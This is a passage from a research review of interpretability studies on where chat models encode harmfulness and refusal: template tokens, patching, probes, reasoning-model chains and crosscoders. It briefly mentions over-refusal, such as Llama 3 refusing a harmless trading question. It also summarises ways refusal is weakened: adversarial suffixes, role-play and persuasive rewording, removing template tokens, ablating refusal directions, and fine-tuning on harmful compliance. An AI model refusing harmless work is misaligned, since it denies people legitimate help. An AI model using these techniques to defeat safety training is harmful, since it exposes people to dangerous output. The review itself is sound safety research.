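A positive δ means the head attends more to the region when the request is harmful. Across the models, large shifts towards the template tokens were more common than large shifts away from them, while for the request tokens, large shifts away were more common. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one head in layer 17 attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request but to "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

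Attention weights from one token add up to 1, so when the request gets less attention, the rest of the prompt must get more. Averaged over all heads, that increase does not always go to the template.

| Model | Text before the request | The request | Template tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.153 | −0.178 | +0.025 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.005 | −0.050 | +0.045 |

In Llama 3, nine tenths of the attention that left the request went to the template tokens after it. In Llama 2, only about a seventh went there, and nearly all the rest went to the first token of the prompt. Heads often attend to the first token when no other token holds useful information, a pattern called an attention sink. Leong and colleagues therefore think that many heads in Llama 2 become inactive on harmful requests. That is plausible, but it makes the attention results for Llama 2 weak evidence that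 the model relies on the template. The averages also include many heads that probably have nothing to do with safety.

### Patching one region at a time

Attention weights show which positions a head attends to, but not what it copies from them or whether that affects the answer. The head copies a value vector from each position, computed from the residual stream at that position.

Leong and colleagues used activation patching on these value vectors. While the model processed the last token of a harmful prompt, they replaced the value vectors in one region, either the request or the template tokens after it, with those from the paired harmless prompt. They did not patch position T, because they took their measurement there.

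The measurement, m, was the position of the final activation along the mean difference between harmless and harmful requests. It separated the two kinds of request with 98.7% accuracy in cross-validation, and Leong and colleagues use it as a quick estimate of whether the model will comply. They express the effect of a patch as a share of the distance between the two requests:

effect = (m(harmful, patched) − m(harmful)) / (m(harmless) − m(harmful))

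If the harmful request scores −4, the harmless one scores 6, and the patch raises the harmful request's score to 3, the effect is 7/10. With an effect of 1, the final activation would match that of the harmless request, at least along this direction.

They ranked the heads by importance and patched progressively more of them. Patching a few important heads had a large effect for the template, but patching the same heads had little effect for the request. In most of the models, the effect for the request stayed well below that for the template even as they patched more heads.

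The template tokens get all their information about a request from the request itself. When the researchers patched the request, they changed only what the last token received from it directly. The template tokens in between still held information from the harmful version. The experiment therefore shows that the last token gets most of its information about harm through the other template tokens.

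A further experiment by Leong and colleagues supports this account. They copied template activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones, layer by layer. The most influential activations were at template positions before the last one, mostly in the middle layers. Safety information seems to move from the request to the earlier template tokens, and then to the final one.

The template tokens also hold information about the request other than whether it is harmful, and patching them moves that information too. When Leong and colleagues kept the harmless version of these tokens in place while the model wrote its answer, the model became far more likely to comply. One answer opened with "A simple math problem!", apparently because of the harmless request the patched tokens came from. A model must also settle the language and format of its answer before the first word, and these decisions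 may depend on the template tokens just as much. Leong and colleagues didn't test any decision unrelated to safety, so their experiment doesn't show that safety decisions depend on these tokens more than other decisions do.

### Reading harmfulness during the answer

Leong and colleagues tested whether a direction for harmfulness found at the template tokens also works on ordinary text, which it would not if those tokens represented harm differently. They built probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one property from an activation, for harmfulness at the template positions. They then applied these probes to the first 50 tokens of harmful and harmless answers.

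In Llama 3 8B, probes from the middle layers (around layer 14 of 32) stayed fairly accurate throughout those 50 tokens, so the direction for harm keeps much of its meaning at ordinary words. This is encouraging for research on documents, because a representation that matters at the template may still be detectable in plain text. However, the harmful and harmless answers also differed in topic, so a probe that only detected dangerous subjects would have transferred too.

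In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) stopped a chat model partway through its answer and inserted the assistant header again. They then compared a probe that read the activation at the inserted header with one that read it at the last token the model had written. The training data contained 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, with a measurement every 25 tokens up to 500.

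The header probes reached more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families and consistently beat the probes on the last written token. Part of their advantage may simply come from the header always being the same. The last written token can be any word, which adds variation that a probe has to filter out.

In a control experiment in Llama 3.1 8B, an inserted line break gave a much weaker signal than any token from the header, even though it is also always the same and can draw on the same preceding text. The word "assistant" often worked best, even by itself. So the identity of the token seems to matter, as well as its position and constancy. Inserting a header that marks the user's turn would show whether the signal depends on the assistant's role or on any change of speaker.

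Zhang and colleagues found harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart at the header before the answer began, whereas Leong and colleagues separated them almost perfectly at the last template token. Two differences between the studies probably explain much of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues based that comparison on a two-dimensional map of the activations, which discards a lot of information. One of their data sources, WildJailbreak, also includes requests that disguise their purpose, and the harm in such a request may become clear only as the answer unfolds.

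Information at the header doesn't guarantee a refusal either. Zhang and colleagues inserted the header into the answers of a DeepSeek reasoning model. This restored fewer refusals than it did in better-aligned models, but the probe still detected nearly all of the harmful answers.

### Why training might favour these tokens

Neither of these studies tested a pretrained base model. Zhang and colleagues use "base model" to mean a chat model they have not modified. The claim that chat training creates the pattern therefore rests largely on an argument about how refusals are trained.

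A refusal usually differs from a helpful answer within the first few words. The model predicts the first word at the last template token, so training on refusals strongly shapes what information is available there. Words that reveal harm can appear anywhere in a request and take many forms, while the template tokens are the same in every conversation, come after the whole request, and are only a few positions from the start of the response.

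This makes it easy for the model to learn to split the work between layers. Heads in earlier layers can collect evidence from the request and write it to the template tokens, where heads in later layers can read it by attending to a familiar token such as "assistant". Leong and colleagues call this a shortcut, and Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute it to repeated training on refusals that follow the header.

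The argument explains why the template tokens are a convenient place to store information about the request. It explains less well why they should hold safety information in particular, since the same reasoning applies to any information that shapes the start of an answer. A proper test would train the same base model twice, once with a fixed template and once with a varying one, and then repeat the patching experiments.

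The closest available evidence comes from further training of finished chat models. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) uses distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to reproduce a larger teacher's predictions. The students learned from harmless instructions, written either in the chat template or without its special markers. The researchers tested all the students in the chat template.

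Training in the template changed the refusal direction much more than training without its markers. After training in the template, the direction's cosine similarity to the student's original direction was 0.53 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.54 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.75 for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with at least 0.97 after training without the markers. On the SORRY-Bench safety test, Gemma's rate of harmful answers rose from 16.0% to 51.4% after training in the template, but only to 19.2% after training without it. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that practising harmless answers in the template weakens a learned link between role tokens and refusal.

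This fits the training argument, but the harmless prompts used to compute the refusal directions came from the same collection as the training data, so some of the change in direction may come from practice on that kind of prompt. The damage also extended beyond the template. When Budathoki and colleagues tested Gemma without chat markers, its rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.9% before training in the template to 71.5% after. If the training had weakened only a link between template tokens and refusal, we would expect a smaller effect on prompts without those tokens.

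### Changing the template or removing parts of it

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) provide evidence in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* that safety does not strictly depend on the particular tokens of a model's official template. If it did, replacing those tokens should disrupt it. They gave four chat models harmful and harmless requests in a plain-text format that another project, Alpaca, had used for training. The format introduces the request with the heading "Instruction" and ends with the heading "Response:".

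At each layer, Li and colleagues measured the angle between the activations at this final colon for pairs of requests. They then subtracted the average angle between two harmless requests from the average angle between a harmless and a harmful one. The difference was close to zero in the first layers, grew quickly in a group of middle layers, and then levelled off. They call the layers that matter most for distinguishing harmful from harmless requests "safety layers".

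Switching to each model's own chat template changed the values slightly, but the difference appeared and levelled off at nearly the same layers. A chat model's ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests therefore does not depend on one sequence of symbols. A colon in plain text can do much of what the official final token does, even in Llama 3 8B, whose template uses dedicated markers.

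The Alpaca format is still a template, because it adds fixed text after the request to mark where the response begins. Li and colleagues looked only at the last position, so they can't tell whether the information arrived there directly from the request or through other tokens. Their results are compatible with those of Leong and colleagues if a chat model can use whatever fixed text separates the request from the answer.

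Budathoki and colleagues ran a harsher test by removing parts of the template on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from the student models before distillation. The study labels these models "Base", but all three are finished chat models.

| Chat model | Full template | Without start-of-text and end-of-turn markers | Without role markers | Request alone |
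|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

The effect of removing the template varies widely between models. Llama gave harmful answers about three times as often without its template, while Gemma's rate rose by only three percentage points. Qwen did worse with only its role markers removed than with no template. A partial template may be the strangest input for Qwen because it resembles neither the conversations nor the ordinary text in its training data.

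With the template tokens removed, between 64% and 86% of the bare requests still led to no harmful answer. This suggests that the decision to refuse does not depend entirely on those tokens. If it did, removing them should have made all three models much less safe. However, the harmless responses were not necessarily all refusals. A chat model that receives a bare request may continue it as a document or write something irrelevant, which a judge would also count as harmless. This could explain why Gemma appears so robust. When Zhao and colleagues counted refusals directly, they found fewer without the post-instruction tokens.

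These results favour a moderate version of Leong and colleagues' claim. Chat models mostly read information about harm from the template's tokens when the template is present, but at least some can find that information elsewhere when the template is missing or different. Leong and colleagues themselves say that not all safety-trained models may rely on the template.

### Summaries at punctuation

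Language models may have learned to gather information at nearly meaningless tokens well before chat training. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) examines how models track positive and negative feelings in short texts, such as stories about several people's moods. It reports that information about these feelings collects at commas, full stops and certain nouns, even though these tokens express no feeling themselves.

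To test whether the model used these summaries, they patched the activations at the commas while keeping the attention patterns fixed. The summaries often mattered about as much as the phrases they summarised, and sometimes more. Their relative importance grew with distance, from 0.29 with no additional tokens to 1.15 with 22. This may be because it is easier to retrieve information from one nearby summary than from a longer stretch of text.

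Like a template token, a full stop has the advantages of being common and coming after the words it summarises. A story about people's moods need not involve a conversation, so ordinary next-token training is probably enough to teach a model to store information this way. Chat training might then only have to change what the model stores and where.

Leong and colleagues found a hint of this continuity in Gemma 2 2B. They compared a request about a bomb with one about a cake, each followed by a quotation mark, and traced which positions influenced the model's decision. The quotation mark had a substantial effect in the middle layers, much like the template tokens after it. They suggest that punctuation at the end of a request can extend the template. They tested a single pair of prompts in a chat model, so the result doesn't show what its base model would do.

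In their study of safety layers, Li and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B. At every layer, the angle between the vectors for a harmless and a harmful request was about the same as the angle between the vectors for two harmless ones. They conclude that base models cannot distinguish the two kinds of request and that models gain this ability through safety training.

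The measurement doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the angle between two activations depends on everything they contain. Suppose that all activations share a component of length 10, that each has unrelated content of length 5 in a direction of its own, and that harmful requests add a component of length 1 in a common direction. Then

cos θ = 100 / 125 for two harmless requests

cos θ = 100 / √(125 × 126) for a harmless and a harmful one

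The angles are 36.9° and 37.2°. This gap is too small to notice in a plot, but a probe that read only the common direction would separate the requests perfectly. If chat training lengthened the harmful component from 1 to 6, the gap would grow to about 8°. The three base models could therefore contain a small but usable difference between harmful and harmless requests. The base models in the 2024 refusal experiment certainly acted on such a difference.

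Li and colleagues do show that the difference at the end of the prompt is much larger in chat models. Together with the results on punctuation, this suggests that base models can already store summaries, and that chat training makes harmfulness a prominent part of the summary just before an answer. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the region-by-region patching on a base model, with a plain-text transcript and a topic such as sentiment as a control. As a second test, they could use crosscoders to count how many chat-specific latents activate mainly on template tokens.

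### Reasoning models add more template tokens

Many newer chat models write a long chain of thought, enclosed in special markers, before they answer. This puts a second fixed sequence of tokens between the request and the answer. The end-of-thinking marker and the line breaks around it can attend to both the request and the chain of thought. Like the end-of-turn marker, this sequence does not appear in ordinary documents.

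Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from a reasoning model's activations and applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models that often answered harmful requests, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same height as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which belong to the fixed end-of-thinking sequence. In the safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, it dropped little or not at all, and sometimes rose.

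The drop does not occur after harmless requests, even though the sequence is identical, so something in the earlier text must trigger it. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that push the activation away from refusal. Disabling a small share of the heads reduced harmful answers to below 10%, which is good evidence that these heads affect the outcome at the end of the reasoning.

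It is less clear whether the models had been about to refuse until then. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, so it may partly detect dangerous subjects. A high value in the middle of the reasoning could just mean that the model was writing about one. Either way, the signal disappears at the template tokens in these models, so those tokens don't always collect evidence of harm and pass it on.

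Whether a model refuses is also determined at points other than the boundaries between request, reasoning and answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four reasoning models 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and others borderline. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain, then scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

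If a model had always decided before reasoning, the answers that followed one chain of reasoning would vary as much as all the answers to that prompt. In all four models, they varied less. Chance can explain only a little of this, because if every answer were a coin flip between 0 and 1, the average standard deviation would fall only from about 0.49 for 25 answers to 0.43 for five. For some prompts, the measured standard deviation fell from about 0.5 to almost zero once the chain was fixed.

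The researchers then examined prompts where the chain made the most difference. In a Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain often determined the outcome. On a request about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 trials when its reasoning began by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do it. When the reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might do it, the average compliance score was 0.98. The second opening presents the request as the model's own problem rather than as coming from another person. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the outcome developed more gradually over the chain.

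The prompts were selected, and when a model refuses every time, the method can't show whether it decided before or during the reasoning. But the results show that the model's own ordinary words can determine whether it refuses, in addition to anything stored at the template tokens before them.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed refusal directions, either from the tokens at the end of the prompt or from all the tokens of the chain of thought. Ablating these directions increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models that answer immediately. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by a relative 5% to 30%. An experiment on a reasoning model that measures only the post-instruction tokens would therefore miss part of the refusal decision, even with the right model and template.

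## Harmfulness and refusal are encoded at different tokens

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their refusal direction represents the decision to refuse or the harm in the request. Ordinary test prompts can't separate the two, because a chat model refuses nearly every plainly harmful request and answers nearly every harmless one. Zhao and colleagues separated them by studying requests that models misjudge and by comparing two positions in the prompt, the last instruction token and the final post-instruction token. In the Llama 3 version of the question about the lights, these are the question mark and the line breaks just before the answer. A document can contain the first position but not the second, so the comparison helps show what a study of base models can find.

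### Refusal without the post-instruction tokens

Zhao and colleagues gave three chat models requests from AdvBench, a public collection of plainly worded harmful instructions. They ran each request with the full chat template and again without the post-instruction tokens.

| Chat model | Refused with post-instruction tokens | Refused without them | Share of refusals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
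| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% | 61% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% | 83% |

They suggest that models may form a refusal signal only after receiving these tokens. That can't be true in general, since most refusals remain in all three models without them. The post-instruction tokens strengthen refusal, considerably in Llama 3, but the request and the opening part of the template are usually enough to produce it.

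The lost refusals are also hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as acceptance. When a request for a tutorial on tricking people lacked the closing marker, Llama 2 began its answer with "Everybody loves a good magic trick" and then promised some psychological techniques. This could be mild compliance, or the chat model could be continuing text that looks like an article title.

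Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar drop in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They attribute it to the unfamiliar format, not necessarily to a missing refusal signal. But the latents they associate with refusal were most active on the final template tokens and much less active when those tokens were absent. Both causes probably contribute, so refusal rates alone don't show what each position represents.

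### Sorting the requests that models misjudge

Zhao and colleagues therefore turned to the activations. For each layer and each of the two positions, they computed two averages: c₁, the mean activation for harmful requests that the model refused, and c₂, the mean activation for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other activations h by

s(h) = cos(h, c₁) − cos(h, c₂)

The score is positive when h points more towards the refused harmful requests than towards the answered harmless ones, and negative when the reverse is true.

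Harm and refusal coincide in requests that the model handles correctly, so those requests can't show which of the two the score tracks. Separating them requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. The researchers took the refused harmless requests from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests with alarming words. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy. Harmful requests that the models answered were rare in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the researchers added SORRY-Bench, a broader collection.

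Suppose that a harmful request slips through. If its activation has a similarity of 0.80 to c₁ and 0.74 to c₂ at the last instruction token, then s is 0.06, and the request falls with the harmful group even though the model answers it. If the similarities at the final template token are 0.70 and 0.78, then s is −0.08, and the request falls with the answered group. (These numbers are invented.)

In all three models, the average scores at the last instruction token mostly marked answered harmful requests as harmful and refused harmless ones as harmless. At the final post-instruction token, the scores reversed, matching whether the model answered or refused. This reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen 2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also checked the two tokens before the last instruction token and the template tokens after it. The last instruction token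 was the only one where the scores matched harmfulness for both groups in every model.

One weakness is that c₂ included XSTest requests that the model had answered. The refused harmless requests also came from XSTest, so they may have resembled c₂ in style as well as in harmlessness. But the same overlap was present at the final template token, where these requests were grouped with the other cluster. The reversal between positions is therefore better evidence than the result at either position alone.

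The scores also help to distinguish ways of getting around refusal, since a model can comply with a harmful request whether or not its activations still mark it as harmful. When the researchers added adversarial strings to the end of harmful requests or placed the requests in elaborate role-play prompts, the refusal score generally became negative, while the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording could lower the harmfulness score too.

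### Steering a judgement instead of an answer

To test whether the signal at the last instruction token affects the model's behaviour, Zhao and colleagues computed a "harmfulness direction", the mean-difference direction between harmful and harmless requests at that token. They computed a refusal direction the same way, using refused and accepted requests at the final template token.

Both directions can cause refusals. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen 2. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but this doesn't by itself show that they have separate functions.

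The researchers therefore designed what they call the reply-inversion task, in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite words. They turned the request into a statement about what a user wants, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

| Direction added to a harmless request | Effect on an ordinary request | Answer to the question about harm |
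|---|---|---|
| None | The model usually helps | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction | Refusals become more common | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction | Refusals become more common | Mostly stays at "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction does not make "No" more likely, as it would if the direction simply pushed the model to refuse. It also makes the model less willing to help with an ordinary request, whereas a general push towards agreeable words such as "Certainly" would make it more willing. A change in how the model judges the request explains both effects. Consistent with this, subtracting the harmfulness direction from a harmful request led the model to answer "No", while subtracting the refusal direction generally did not.

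The main comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the researchers applied the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, but added the refusal direction to the whole input, including the template. They used the whole input because the refusal direction had almost no effect in Qwen 2 when they added it only to the request. So the difference in the main results could come from either the direction or the tokens it was added to.

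The failed attempt in Qwen 2 is the more useful comparison. With both directions confined to the text before the question, the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement and the refusal direction did very little. Adding the harmfulness direction only at the template tokens would complete the test. A small effect there would strengthen the case that the two positions have different roles.

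The task also depends on the model answering the question about harm. Some models ignored it and responded to the original request, so Zhao and colleagues had to reword the prompt for different models. They got similar results with several wordings, which makes it less likely that the effect comes from one particular phrase.

Treating harmfulness as a single direction is a simplification. In Qwen 2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other kinds of harm, while the corresponding refusal directions had an average similarity of 0.89. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence from requests in that category made the model answer "No" every time. The direction for adult content worked just as well, but the one for political campaigning produced "No" only 32% of the time, and the average of all categories'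 directions did so 52% of the time. A study that uses examples of only one kind of harm may therefore miss others.

This also limits how well the harmfulness score works as a safety filter. The filter detected 75.0% of requests that use persuasion to get past Qwen 2, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text, detected 17.8%. But it detected only 21.5% of the sexual content from an OpenAI test set. Detection rose to 94.1% after the researchers added a few examples from that category to the filter's harmful average, which suggests the activations contained a signal that the first set of examples hadn't captured.

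Finally, Zhao and colleagues trained the chat models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score at the last instruction token hardly changed. Apparently, refusal is easy to train away without removing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests that it normally depends on. This would make sense if the distinction came from pretraining and chat training only connected it to refusal, but such a short run of further training can't show where the distinction came from, because all three models had already gone through chat training.

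### Features upstream of refusal

If the model first recognises harm and then refuses, weakening the harm signal should weaken the refusal signal. Yeo and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they took the ten latents with directions most similar to the refusal direction. They used gradients to estimate each latent's effect on the start of a refusal, and kept the 20 with the largest effects.

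They repeated the selection for seven categories of harmful request. They used "refusal latents" for the latents that appeared in all seven categories (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and "harm latents" for the rest. When they multiplied the harm latents' activations by −3, the refusal latents became much less active at the final template tokens.

| Chat model | Fall in refusal latents after reversing harm latents | The same, after reversing random latents | Fall in the probability of "I" after reversing harm latents | The same, after reversing random latents |
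|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The first two columns show relative decreases, and the last two show changes in the probability that the answer starts with "I", as refusals often do. The random sets were 100 times larger than the sets of harm latents, so disturbing many latents does not by itself explain the effect. The results support a causal path from harm to refusal, with the final step at the template tokens.

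The experiment shows that category-specific latents influence shared ones, but it doesn't establish a clear boundary between harm and refusal. It counted latents that appeared in all seven categories as refusal latents, which would include a latent for danger in general. One of Llama's refusal latents responds to themes of violence and the consequences of conflict, which sounds more like harm. The selection also started from latents close to the refusal direction, so it would have missed any representation of harm that pointed in a different direction.

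A second experiment by Yeo and colleagues fits the results on misjudged requests. They compared harmful requests in innocent-sounding disguises with plain versions of the same requests. When a disguise worked on Llama, the refusal latents were 40% less active than for the plain version, but the harm latents were only 10% less active. In Gemma, the reductions were 73% and 49%. The disguises therefore left the harm signal mostly intact in Llama but not in Gemma. Yeo and colleagues point out that rewording often replaces the words that harm latents respond to.

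Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, worked backwards from the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They took the strength of refusal to be the projection of the final template token's activation onto the refusal direction r̂ in layer 15. They then calculated how a small change to the activation at each position i in layer 5 would alter it:

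gᵢ = ∂(r̂ · x at the final token in layer 15) / ∂(xᵢ in layer 5)

For a latent with direction d, the sum of gᵢ · d over all prompt positions estimates how strongly adding the latent would increase refusal. A latent with a large positive sum is a candidate cause of refusal, and one with a large negative sum should make refusal less likely.

They applied the method to three harmless requests they had written to be borderline cases for refusal. For a request for a strategy for hugging a person, the top latent represented sexual content. For one about an experiment with new bacteria, it represented infectious disease, and for one about getting a client to pay, it represented scams. Adding any of these latents at the prompt tokens made the model refuse on matching grounds, such as the danger of working with a pathogen. For the hugging request, latents for greetings and friendly gestures worked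 in the opposite direction.

The explanations in these refusals are suggestive, but a model could be set to refuse before it generates a reason. Stronger evidence is that the gradients predicted which latents would cause refusal. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they chose layer 5 arbitrarily and that three handmade prompts are not a representative sample. The experiment therefore illustrates how a specific kind of harm can lead to refusal, but doesn't show how often refusals arise this way.

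Both groups worked with chat models, but they used dictionaries other researchers had trained on base-model activations. The Gemma base model therefore has latents for scams and infectious disease. This is unsurprising, since documents discuss both, but it means chat training need not create every part of the path to refusal.

### Harmfulness in base models

A document-style prompt can contain a whole harmful request, including its last token. If chat models recognise harm at those tokens, a base model could in principle do the same, and a researcher could find the signal without a chat template. The refusal signal is harder to find because it is strongest at template tokens, and only a prompt written as a transcript has a substitute for them.

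Zhao and colleagues did not test whether base models contain a usable harmfulness signal. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) argued that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, because simple classifiers could separate harmful from ordinary inputs with almost 100% accuracy from the early layers. But harmful and ordinary requests usually contain different words, so classifiers could separate them even if the model did not represent harm. More recent studies have tested base models directly, with varying success in ruling out differences in wording as the explanation.

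In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) examined 12 small models from four families. Each family had a base version, a chat version and a copy of the chat version from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Every model received the bare request without a chat template. Llorente-Saguer computed a direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts after removing their final punctuation, which was essential because nearly all the harmful prompts ended in a full stop and hardly any of the harmless ones did.

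He measured success by the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.982, and the lowest value, from the Gemma 3 base model, was 0.970. Within a family, the three versions differed by at most 0.013. Removing the refusal direction left the harm signal almost intact, as expected from the results of Zhao and colleagues. The signal was nearly as strong in the base models as in the chat models.

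The directions also transferred from base to chat models in three of the four families, with a loss of at most 0.010 in AUROC. Gemma 3 was the exception. With a 1% false alarm rate on harmless prompts, the chat model's own direction detected 75.1% of harmful prompts, but the base model's direction detected only 17.5%. Gemma's base and chat models both distinguish harmful prompts, but their directions were 73° apart.

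An earlier study by Llorente-Saguer, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), reports perfect separation between harmful prompts and harmless ones with aggressive wording in six small models, including base versions. The result calls for some caution, because differences in how people wrote the two sets of prompts can also produce a perfect score. A better test uses pairs of prompts that share the same alarming words.

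Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran such a test on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using XSTest, which pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with how to kill a person. Tsatsos trained probes on some types of question and tested them on others, using the average activation over the last eight tokens of the bare prompt. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. The base models' activations therefore contain information about harm that the classifier could not get from the wording.

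The probes' advantage was smaller on a second collection, OR-Bench, where they scored between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. They flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes therefore partly detect the appearance of harm. This might be a property of the base models, or the probes may have had too few training examples to isolate the signal for actual harm.

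These results contradict the conclusion in Li and colleagues' study of safety layers that base models cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They also suggest that chat training often leaves the distinction in roughly the same place. When Tsatsos applied each base model's probe unchanged to the chat version, its AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.006 to +0.027, even though the underlying direction had rotated by 17° to 34°.

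*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared matched base and chat models and concluded that their moral distinctions come from pretraining, while later training strengthens some and weakens others. In Llama 3.1 8B, concepts related to care became easier to separate, whereas in Qwen 2.5 7B all five moral categories became harder to separate. Moral categories are not the same as harmful requests, but these results are another reason to expect the basis for judging harm to form before chat training.

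A direction found in documents may nevertheless look quite different from the refusal direction. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer found that a harm direction from the words of the prompt was about 73° from the one at the final template token. Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts when applied to the activations used to find the other, with an AUROC of at least 0.91. The angle partly reflects his method, since he took the highest value of each dimension over many tokens for the prompt's words but used a single token for the template. The reply-inversion task is better evidence for distinguishing harm from refusal because it measures the directions' effects.

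So far, the evidence from base models only concerns whether harmfulness can be detected in them. Llorente-Saguer and Tsatsos measured whether a classifier could read harmfulness from the activations, but did not steer the models to test whether they use this information. A base model could represent that a request is harmful because this helps predict the topic or tone of the next sentence, without using the same direction to judge whether something is dangerous.

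The reply-inversion task could test this because it requires a judgement instead of a refusal and doesn't depend on a chat template. A researcher could write a document with several requests, each followed by the question about harm and the correct answer, and end it with the question about the lights. If adding a harmfulness direction from the base model changed that model's next word from "No" to "Certainly", the base model would already be able to judge harm, and chat training could connect that judgement to refusal. If the direction worked only in the chat model, probes on base models would be detecting information that chat training later put to a new use.

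## Comparing a base model and its chat version feature by feature

In most of the experiments on refusal, sycophancy and the persona, researchers chose a behaviour to study in advance. Such experiments can't reveal changes from chat training that nobody thought to test for. In model diffing, researchers instead compare the internal representations of two models and look for any differences, much as programmers compare two versions of a program.

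*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which researchers can use to compare a base model with its chat version. It is a sparse autoencoder fitted to both models at once, with one vector per model for each latent. If only the chat model's vector is nonzero, the latent may represent something that chat training added.

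### One dictionary for two models

Researchers run both models on the same text and record their activations at the same token and layer. Let x be the base model's activation and y the chat model's. The crosscoder computes a single strength for each latent j from the two together:

fⱼ = ReLU(pⱼ · x + qⱼ · y + bⱼ)

It then reconstructs each activation with that model's own vectors, u for the base model and v for the chat model (leaving out a constant):

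x̂ = Σ fⱼuⱼ

ŷ = Σ fⱼvⱼ

In the original version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖)

The last term is the L1 penalty. It adds the lengths of the two vectors, so even a short second vector raises it noticeably. If v has length 1, giving u a length of 0.1 raises the sum from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty instead used the length of u and v joined into one long vector, it would rise only to about 1.005. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because it encourages latents that belong to one model.

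The relative norm difference turns the two lengths into a label:

Δⱼ = ½ × (1 + (‖vⱼ‖ − ‖uⱼ‖) / max(‖vⱼ‖, ‖uⱼ‖))

The measure is 0 if only the base model's vector has any length, 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long, and 1 if only the chat model's vector has any length. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent base-only up to 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9. "Only" is slightly loose, since at 0.9 the base model's vector is still a fifth as long as the chat model's.

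Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder with a million latents to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. The two vectors of a shared latent almost always pointed in similar directions, but in a few thousand cases they did not. The researchers suspect that in these cases the chat model uses an old concept in a new way. Some base-only latents represented conversations in which the assistant behaves unlike Claude.

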